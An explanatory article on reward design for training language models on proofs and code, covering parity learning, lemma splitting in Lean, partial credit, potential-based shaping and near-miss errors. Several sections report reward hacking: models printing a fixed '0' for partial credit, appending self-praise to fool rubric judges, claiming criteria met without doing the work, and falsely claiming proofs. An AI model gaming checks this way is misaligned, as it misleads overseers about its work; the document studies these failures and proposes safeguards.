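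Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal as the variance of the gradient between one secret subset and another. They proved that

signal ≤ G²/2^d

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer made no progress at around 30 bits.

For parity, the theorem assumes uniformly random inputs, a subset drawn at random from all 2^d possibilities, and either squared error or one of a common class of classification losses. It holds for any differentiable network, so a larger network doesn't avoid the problem unless G also grows enormously.

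The theorem concerns gradients averaged over all inputs, and other methods can still learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't rule out training on a few examples at a time. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only a number of examples proportional to d. Choosing the inputs carefully can also restore the signal, according to *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025). For example, if an input contains a single 1, the output shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the subset, so inputs of this kind split the problem into d separate questions.

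### Supplying the intermediate answers

Training can also include the answers to intermediate steps. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) grouped the secret positions into pairs. The network learns the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on until one value remains. With 32 input bits and 16 secret positions, there are about 601 million possible subsets. The split version has 15 steps, each combining two earlier values, with 11,255 possible pairs across all steps.

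Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn the split task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Full gradient descent on the final answer alone needs exponentially many updates. The polynomial bound assumes that the network is wide enough, that training changes only its recurrent weights, and that the network receives the correct result of every earlier step during training. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It learned nothing about 32-bit parity from final answers in over two million steps, but learned it easily with the intermediate answers.

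Later proofs cover transformers that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if training supplies the correct steps. If the transformer has to generate the steps itself, it still learns quickly when extra data are used to check them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, extended the result to transformers with several layers. Their training removes the written steps one level at a time, so learning the parity of a 16-bit subset takes four stages. The trained network answers without writing any steps.

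Both proofs assume a network already suited to the task. The size of the subset is a power of two, attention depends only on position, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product, so the network only has to learn which values to combine. Huang and colleagues also restrict each step to results from lower levels, round the attention weights to whole numbers and use special connections between layers. So these theorems don't guarantee that an ordinary language model will learn from intermediate answers. Training sometimes fails even in small experiments. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), 15 of 18 transformers trained on intermediate answers solved parity almost perfectly, while the other three stayed at chance. Training on final answers alone gave 66% accuracy at 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs.

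Someone has to supply the intermediate answers, and for parity that person must already know the secret subset. Nobody can supply these answers for an unproved theorem, so the prover has to propose its own steps, and a checker has to confirm them without knowing the solution.

### Lemmas in a Lean prover

*Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that does this in Lean. Maestro handles lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove a theorem, as follows.

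1. A prover tries the theorem directly. If it fails, it reports what it tried, what seems to be missing and any counterexample it has found.
2. A planner proposes lemmas and an argument that derives the theorem from them. A language-model judge rejects plans that rely on a false statement, and plans in which one lemma is as hard as the theorem itself.
3. A translator writes the plan in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` wherever a lemma still needs a proof. Lean accepts the placeholder temporarily, so it can check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them.
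4. Several provers work on the lemmas at once, and Lean checks each finished proof.
5. A coordinator reads all the reports and can revise any part of the plan, including lemmas that already have proofs.

Some proposed lemmas are false. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025) found that in *Hilbert*, an earlier prover that also splits theorems, false lemmas often omitted a condition or overlooked Lean's rules for natural numbers, which have no negatives. In Lean, the natural number 3 − 5 is 0, so the statement a − b + b = a fails when a = 3 and b = 5. A system that assumed every lemma was true could use its whole budget trying to prove a false one. When one of Maestro's provers finds a counterexample to a lemma, it checks the counterexample in Lean and reports it, and the coordinator corrects or removes the lemma.

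Other lemmas are true but don't help prove the theorem, and Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether they are true. In one algebra problem, most of the lemmas depended on an early choice of curve that turned out to be wrong. The coordinator discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which already had proofs, kept six and added 11 for a new curve. The proof was complete 1.4 hours later.

Across four models, a plain coding agent proved an average of 33 of 89 theorems from recent research papers, while Maestro proved 54 with the same models. Li and colleagues also tested splitting without a coordinator on FATE-X, a set of 100 difficult algebra problems.

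| Method | Proved with Claude Fable 5 | Proved with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 77 | 70 |
| Splitting without a coordinator | 76 | 72 |
| Maestro | 91 | 84 |

Splitting up a long proof made almost no difference on its own, probably because a strong agent does this without being told to. Most of Maestro's advantage seems to come from detecting bad plans and replacing them.

Splitting appears to help much more in Varambally and colleagues' experiments. Their system solved 98.36% of a set of competition problems with two levels of splitting, compared with 75% for a prover working alone. But the lone prover had only four attempts, while the full system had many more and used a stronger general model to plan. With a weaker planner, the system solved 13.3% of problems from the Putnam, a university competition, while a version of the prover that corrected its own mistakes had solved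 13.4% without any planner. A poor split can therefore lose the benefit calculated in the lock arithmetic.

### Checking the steps or only the outcome

Lean applies the same rules to a lemma as to a whole proof, so a proof whose steps all pass, including the one that combines them, also passes as a whole. For reasoning in ordinary language, the step checker is often a process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer.

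An outcome reward can credit a right answer that came from bad reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) compared training on final answers alone with training that also required consistent reasoning. The reasoning check raised average accuracy from 37.12% to 41.70% for a model with 8 billion weights, and from 43.15% to 47.07% for one with 14 billion. *PRIME* attributes the difference to lucky guesses, which answer-only training rewards. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish the cause.

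A process reward model provides more information than an exact check but is less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to reward hacking, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process rewards "easier to hack if mis-specified". Small error rates also compound over many steps. If a model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it approves every step of a correct 50-step proof only 36% of the time.

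Training a step checker may not require a label for every step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a checker only for predicting whether the final answer was right, and its judgements of individual steps improved too. The explanation depends on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, so the method should work less well where lucky guesses are common.

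If a task has a reliable outcome check, solutions should be accepted based on that check, and step scores should only guide the search. If step scores also determine acceptance, an optimiser may collect rewards for plausible steps without finishing the task. A proof in prose has no separate final answer to check, so someone has to read every step or translate the proof into Lean.

### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

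Suppose a programmer splits sorting into three parts: sorting the first half of the list, sorting the second half, and merging the two. The specification for the merge requires a list in increasing order that contains every number in either half and no others. A merge that drops repeated numbers satisfies it. For the list [2, 1, 3, 2], the sorted halves are [1, 2] and [2, 3], and this merge returns [1, 2, 3]. Every part passes its check, but the result is missing one of the 2s.

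Lean would expose the mistake if the specification for the whole program required the output to be a rearrangement of the input, because that requirement doesn't follow from the specification for the merge. It is worth checking, before writing the parts, that their specifications imply the specification for the whole. But if the specification for the whole has the same gap, Lean will accept the program.

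Li and colleagues report a task whose specification differed from the textbook definition. The task was to write push–relabel, a standard algorithm for calculating how much can flow through a network of pipes, but the specification treated a pipe listed twice differently. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook algorithm, which passed all the tests. A worker trying to prove the program correct then found a network on which it violated the specification. Maestro keeps the specification fixed, so it changed the program, and with Opus 5 it proved the new version correct.

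That was the right repair if the specification described what the user wanted. If the user expected the textbook treatment, the proved program gives unwanted answers for some networks that the unproved one handled as expected. To check which is true, the user can work out a few awkward examples by hand, such as a list with a repeated number or a network with a repeated pipe, and compare the answers with what the specification requires.

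## Giving partial credit and preventing its abuse

When a task can't be split into parts that a checker can confirm one at a time, the evaluator can still give an incomplete attempt part of the score, which is a form of shaping. Suppose the 20-digit lock displays how many digits of each guess are right. Changing one digit at a time and watching the count opens the lock within 21 tries instead of about a million. But if 19 correct digits earn 95% of the reward, finding the last one adds little. Partial credit guides the search towards the target, but it also creates points short of the target where an optimiser can get a high reward by stopping or by repeating the same steps.

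*Agnostics* (2025) describes training a language model with 4 billion parameters to program in Lua. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions, and some programs printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

Printing "0" always earns 0.2, while an honest attempt that crashes earns nothing. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average than printing "0" only if they pass more than a quarter as often as they crash. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, with the remaining 0.4 given in proportion to the tests passed. If wrong answers pass no tests, honest attempts on this scale must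 pass more often than they crash to earn more on average than printing "0".

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

For tasks made up of moves between states, such as the cliff walk, there is a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it is safe to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, and a reward shrinks by this factor for every move of delay.

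In an example task, doors lead from room A to room B, from B to room C, and from C back to A. Another door in C leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. A designer might add a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B or from B to C, since both bring the agent closer to the goal. The potential form could instead use Φ = 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9.

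| Move | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| C to the goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

With the progress bonus, an agent that starts in A and walks straight to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33. An agent that circles forever collects 1.9 on its first lap and then 0.729 times as much on each lap as on the one before. This adds up to about 7.0, so the bonus makes circling the best policy. With the potential-based reward, a lap is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, and walking to the goal is worth 2.43, the same as without any added reward.

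The same cancellation happens on any path. If the path visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every Φ in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The term at the end is zero if Φ is zero wherever the task ends, and it fades away if the task never ends. Every policy's total from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some task. A designer who knows more about the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task.

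The historical example of circling is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance and ride to a goal at the same time. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, a rider gets up to 60 metres closer to a distant goal on every lap, then loses the same distance without penalty. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would have penalised riding away.

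The theorem concerns the best policy, which limited training may never reach. Q-learning starts from a guess about the value of each action. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no added rewards but has Φ built into its starting guesses. Φ can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good it is. In a maze, a Φ based on straight-line distance to the goal gives a high potential to a dead end separated from the goal by only a wall. The agent will eventually learn to leave the dead end, but the computing budget may run out first.

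The theorem also doesn't help if the original reward is wrong. If a sorting test checks only that the output is in order, a program can pass by returning an empty list, and potential-based shaping leaves the reward for doing so unchanged.

Potential-based shaping also does little when a language model submits a single finished answer. If the potential Φ is the fraction of tests passed, it must return to zero when the task ends, which cancels the credit the answer earned. Shaping is more useful for an agent that runs tests and revises its program many times. The agent gains credit for each newly passed test, loses about as much for each newly broken one, and ends with no net credit if it abandons the task with nine of ten tests passed. Most partial credit for language models lacks this final deduction, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it.

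### Credit for passing some of the tests

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed with one given only for passing every test. They trained three models for 768 steps with GRPO, sampling 16 programs per problem, and repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that the models solved.

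| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

A difference of two percentage points is only about eight problems, so no single row is strong evidence, but partial credit did worse in all four comparisons at 16 attempts. In the DeepSeek run with GRPO, partial credit sped up progress early on, but that lead disappeared.

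Partial credit should help most when none of the 16 programs is fully correct, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives no direction. Li and colleagues examined 392 such problems and had a stronger model sort the failures into near misses and programs on the wrong track. Those on the wrong track used an unsuitable algorithm, were too slow or fitted only the tests. Both kinds occurred in 318 problems, and in 116 of those, the best program on the wrong track passed more tests than the best near miss. For example, one problem required computing products of many numbers, reduced to a remainder. A program that built one enormous product and divided it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

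Easy tests may be part of the problem, since a program can collect most of the marks without handling any hard cases. *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting tests by difficulty. Li and colleagues tried a version of this on the DeepSeek model, which scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16, no better than with a plain count of tests passed.

### Credit for resembling a known answer

Many real software projects are hard to run automatically, so tests aren't always available during training. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded similarity to a known fix. A 70-billion-weight model read a bug report and the relevant files, then wrote a patch. A standard Python routine compared this patch with the one the project's developers had accepted and scored it from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical text). A badly formatted answer scored −1.

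When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained to imitate worked examples and 5.4% for the original model. The original model got the format right only 12.2% of the time, so some of the improvement comes from better formatting. Wei and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing reward for reproducing the developers' patch exactly. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the similarity reward produced better repairs. This is a weak comparison, though, because most correct patches don't match the reference character for character. A reward for passing all the tests would have been a stronger baseline.

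Wei and colleagues report no gaming, but they warn that the score may discourage fixes that work equally well but look different. Fung's sorting function shows how badly text similarity can rank programs. It has 101 characters including spaces and line breaks, so the version with the wrong sign scores 0.99. Python's own command `a.sort()` sorts correctly but has only eight characters, so it can't score above 0.15. *Satori-SWE* (2025) found that a similarity reward reduced syntax errors without improving the model's reasoning, as one would expect from a score that mostly measures how the text looks.

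### Credit for meeting some of the criteria

When a question has no tests or reference answer, a language model can judge a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to follow complicated instructions. Before training, it met every criterion on 51.4% of their test prompts. This rose to 58.1% with a reward for meeting all the criteria and to 53.6% with a reward for the fraction met. The fractional reward did better on one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, with 64.4% against 56.4%. *AdvancedIF* also reports an average of 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores it lists for that mix average 52.8%. The benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it counts only complete successes, but anyone with a narrow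 target would also count only those.

Early in these experiments, the model learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" He and colleagues trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and one against answers that break off in the middle. The same trick still appeared in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric without giving the derivation it asked for. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't prevent this if the judge accepts such claims.

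Better judges help up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even so, when the checkers compared the model trained with the strong judge to the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric and the original on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

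### A program that knows nine answers

Suppose a sorting task has ten tests, and seven of them mix negative and non-negative numbers. One program returns stored answers for nine of the test lists and earns 0.9. Another implements *bsort* but omits the "not" that handles the sign, so it fails the seven mixed lists and earns 0.3. Adding the "not" would make it work on every list, while the program with stored answers can't sort at all.

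If the cheating program passes every test that the honest one passes, no weighting or cap based on these ten tests can put the honest program ahead, as long as passing an extra test never lowers the score. Safeguards can still change which approach scores higher on average over many attempts. Suppose honest attempts produce a fully correct program with probability p and otherwise contain the same slip. Without safeguards, they score p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the cheat's 0.9 only if p is above 86%.

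| Safeguard | Stored answers | Honest program with the slip | Honest attempts pay more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | p is above 86% |
| Partial credit faded to half | 0.45 | 0.15 | p is above 35% |
| Partial credit capped at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | p is above 0 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0 | 0 | p is above 0 |
| Ten fresh tests | 0 | about 0.3 | always |

**A final gate** gives credit only to programs that pass every test. This removes the incentive to stop at nine of the ten tests, but it also removes the partial scores that guide the search. As with step scores, the search can instead keep using partial credit, with the gate applied only when choosing which program to accept. The gate then rejects a program that stores nine answers, though the search may have spent most of its time improving it, but still accepts one that stores all ten.

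**Fading** keeps the slope at the start and lowers the partial credit as training goes on. With GRPO, a gradual fade has less effect than you would expect from the table, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of programs. If no program in a group passes everything, halving all their scores leaves the update unchanged, so the fade has no effect on that group until the credit reaches zero. Li and colleagues switched the credit off completely after 256 of their 768 steps and got 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

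Capping partial credit leaves a large gap between the reward for a partial answer and the reward for a complete one. The drawback is that the reward stops rising at the cap. With a cap of 0.3, a program gains nothing between its third test and its tenth. If the reward also includes bonuses for speed, format or comments, each bonus needs its own cap, and the total needs one too, because three bonuses of 0.3 add up to as much reward as the nine stored answers.

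**Fresh tests** are the only safeguard in the table that ranks the honest program above the one that stores answers. The stored answers are useless on new lists, while the honest program still sorts those without mixed signs. But someone has to supply correct answers for the new tests, or a rule that can check any output. For sorting, such a rule takes only a few lines of code. Fresh tests also make scores noisier. With ten random tests, the honest program's score varies around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so all programs in a group should be run on the same tests.

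Reusing old tests in new combinations is not enough. If the evaluator picks five of the original ten at random each time, the two programs still average 0.9 and 0.3. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to rubrics, removing 30% or 50% of the criteria at random at each training step. On science questions, the average score given by a stronger judge late in training was about 57%, compared with 50.4% without removal. Scores still fell from their peak, but by 18.0 and 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Random removal makes it riskier for a model to depend on any one criterion, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

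Grouping works better on rubrics than it would on the ten tests, because an answer that games a rubric usually lacks something that a good answer has. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied medical questions, for which rubrics often give separate credit for the urgent decision and for minor advice. Training on the sum of these credits raised a model's score on such rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that doctors had written and that training never used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, the score on the doctors' criteria was 34.9. Adding conditions that void a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Putting all the rubric's criteria into a single group did equally well on the doctors' criteria, but in about two thirds of the batches of answers to one question, every answer received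 the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from. All these scores come from a language-model judge, and even the best trained model scored far below the untrained one on the doctors' criteria.

### What to try, in order

1. Keep the all-or-nothing reward and sample more attempts. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a group of 16 contains a success 15% of the time and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. The cost is four times the computing, and nobody has to defend a new reward against abuse.
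2. If successes are still too rare, train on easier problems of the same kind first, with the same reward. At one success in a million, larger groups won't help.
3. Split the task if a checker can confirm the parts, as Lean does with lemmas.
4. If the task consists of many moves or revisions, add rewards in the potential form, and make sure that Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, including at a time limit.
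5. Use ordinary partial credit only when these options fail. Draw fresh tests, cap the total well below the reward for a complete solution, and group criteria that are worthless separately. Similarity to a reference answer is a last resort for tasks where nothing can be run.
6. Before training with any partial credit, score some deliberately bad answers, such as a program that prints "0", one with stored answers and a response that praises itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did something similar by editing an untrained model's medical answers. Under the summed rubric, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.
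7. During training, plot the share of complete solutions separately from the partial credit. If the credit keeps rising for a few hundred steps while complete solutions don't, stop the run and read what the model is submitting.

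## Why language models' proofs and code often miss by a little

Many of language models' failed answers read like correct proofs or programs and are wrong in only one step, unlike exploits or nonsense. This is partly because of how models learn to write.

A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time. Training lowers the average penalty per token, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 tokens, and the model gives one of them, a minus sign, a probability of only 10%. The penalty for that token is 2.3. If the other 999 average 0.3 each, the total is about 302, and the sign accounts for less than 1% of it. Raising the sign's probability to 99% would lower the total by 2.3, while lowering the penalty for every other token by 1% would lower it by 3. But if the model gives the remaining 90% to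 a plus sign, it will get the sign wrong nine times in ten, and each of those proofs will be invalid.

The training penalty is lowest when every probability is accurate, so training doesn't push a model towards the wrong sign. But fixing the decisive token lowers the penalty only slightly, so one would expect a model to become fluent before it becomes reliable. Like a reward model that overlooks small errors, this penalty hardly separates a correct proof from its near misses. Developers still use it to teach proof writing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with it on examples of up to 425,984 tokens, and in a text of that length one sign has almost no effect on the average penalty.

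Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, which should help, but in mathematics the score has often depended only on the final number. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) link some odd mistakes to this way of scoring. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked for a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that the solutions were all the positive even numbers, but then gave 2 as its answer on the assumption that the box needed a single number.

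### How errors accumulate

If each step of a proof is correct with probability r, independently of the others, all n steps are correct with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Even a model that averages one error in 100 steps will get most 100-step proofs wrong. If its error rate falls by a factor of ten, it can write proofs ten times as long with the same success rate.

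One objection to this calculation is that errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model is 99.9% reliable per step on nine problems out of ten, and 90.9% reliable on the tenth. Its average reliability is still 99%, but it completes 81% of its 100-step proofs instead of 37%. A model can also correct some of its mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and it completes 82% of its 100-step proofs.

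Evidence supports both replies. Petrov and colleagues found that models often tried the same wrong strategy in every attempt at a problem. Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second version of their model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts helped little. Clustering therefore makes the average proof more likely to succeed but makes retries less useful on the problems that remain unsolved.

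Models used to be poor at noticing their mistakes. In early 2025, the models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always claimed to have solved the problem, with two attempts by OpenAI's o3 as the notable exceptions. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report a large improvement on BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are asked to prove false statements from research papers. In 168 responses on the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false 77 times and otherwise said it could not prove it. Not every strong model does as well. On the October edition, Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, below the 66.7% that a model would get by always declining to give a proof.

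### Near misses in proofs

A missing case is the easiest kind of near miss to see. To prove that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, one can factor it:

n³ − n = (n − 1)·n·(n + 1)

The product (n − 1)n(n + 1) is divisible by 3 for every integer n. If n = 3k, the middle factor is divisible by 3, and if n = 3k + 1, the first factor is. A proof that stops there contains no false statement, but it is incomplete because it omits the case n = 3k + 2, which includes 5 and 8. In that case, the last factor is divisible by 3.

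Other near misses come from misapplying a theorem. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on an interval that includes its endpoints, such as [0, 1], but may not reach one on (0, 1), which excludes them. For example, f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as one likes on (0, 1) but never reaches a maximum. A valid and an invalid use of the theorem can therefore differ only in their brackets.

A wrong calculation can also reverse a conclusion. The problem that QwQ answered with 2 asks for which powers k a certain sum is always divisible by n + 1. For k = 4 and n = 7, the sum is

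1⁴ + 7⁴ + 21⁴ + 35⁴ + 35⁴ + 21⁴ + 7⁴ + 1⁴ = 3,395,016

which is divisible by 8. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave 1,894,391, which isn't, and so wrongly ruled out k = 4. The two figures differ by 1,500,625, which is exactly 35⁴, so the model apparently left out one of the eight terms.

Unproved steps are harder to classify, because a one-line gap may take pages to fill. One of the olympiad problems asked for a proof that every polynomial meeting certain conditions has a root that isn't a real number. Google's Flash-Thinking checked the polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, n and then claimed the result for all polynomials. Filling that gap would mean solving the problem, even though the answer looks close to a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

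Whether a near miss counts as a failure depends on the marking. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a standard that gives 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the proof relies on is unproved. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, mathematicians marking research problems accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. The proof about n³ − n with the missing case would get 0 under the first rule and probably pass under the second.

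### Near misses in code

In Python, this function is meant to return the last k items of a list:

```
def last(items, k):
    return items[-k:]
```

The Python slice `items[-k:]` is meant to return the last k items of a list. For the list [4, 7, 9] and k = 2, it returns [7, 9]. With k = 0 it should return an empty list, but it returns all three items, because −0 is the same as 0 and the slice starts at the beginning. Tests that try only ordinary values don't catch errors like this one, which occur at the boundary of the allowed inputs.

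An obvious repair is to count from the front with `items[len(items) - k:]`, which fixes the k = 0 case but breaks some calls where k is larger than the length of the list. When k is 4, for example, the old version returned all three items of this list, but the new one returns only `[9]`. Replacing the starting point with `max(len(items) - k, 0)` handles both cases.

Programmers make such mistakes too. SymPy, a widely used mathematics library, has a function that finds the numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The function didn't handle values of a divisible by p, for which x = 0 is always a solution. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, it failed to return 0.

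### From 30% to full marks

Petrov and colleagues had experts grade proofs that 11 models wrote for the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted every problem four times. Seven models averaged under 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. The best result was 12.6 out of 42 points (30%), from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest.

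In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by solving five of its six problems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu each got full marks at the 2026 IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The *AutoFyn Technical Report*, which used the strict marking rule, reports that Claude Fable 5 also completed all six problems.

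Neither Chinese company's announcement, as The Standard reports it, explains how its system works, but other sources describe several changes.

The models of early 2025 may already have been closer to success than their scores suggested. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the research group Epoch AI argues that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed for these problems in March 2025, and that minor improvements could probably enable them to solve them. This is plausible because errors accumulate over a long proof, so making each step modestly more reliable greatly improves the success rate.

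Developers also began to train models specifically to write and check proofs. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of Nemotron on 414,890 examples, of which only 14% were proofs written from scratch. In another 57%, the task was to judge whether a proof was correct, and in the rest it was to revise an earlier attempt or assess a judgement. OpenAI instead credited general-purpose techniques for its 2025 system. In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei called the system an experimental reasoning model that wrote proofs in ordinary language without tools.

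The third change is how much computing goes into each problem. Nemotron's entry for the 2026 IMO worked as follows.

1. Three versions of the model write 384 proofs of a problem, following eight different sets of instructions.
2. Two versions judge every proof eight times each, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements are 1.
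3. If it accepts none, the models revise up to 16 of the best proofs using the judges' criticisms, and produce 192 new ones. This can continue for up to eight rounds.
4. All three versions then mark each finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

The entry scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, after generating about 2.31 billion tokens for six problems. But more computing isn't always necessary. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports an expert-graded score more than double that of an earlier system using the same model, at about a tenth of the cost.

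### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software has a similar gap between passing an automatic check and being correct. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured this gap by showing 296 AI-written patches to four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. The patches were for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

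The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejected patches are near misses in correctness. The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Untidy code that does its job is still correct for users. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism as human contributors normally do. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

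The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the same question, whether a maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026).

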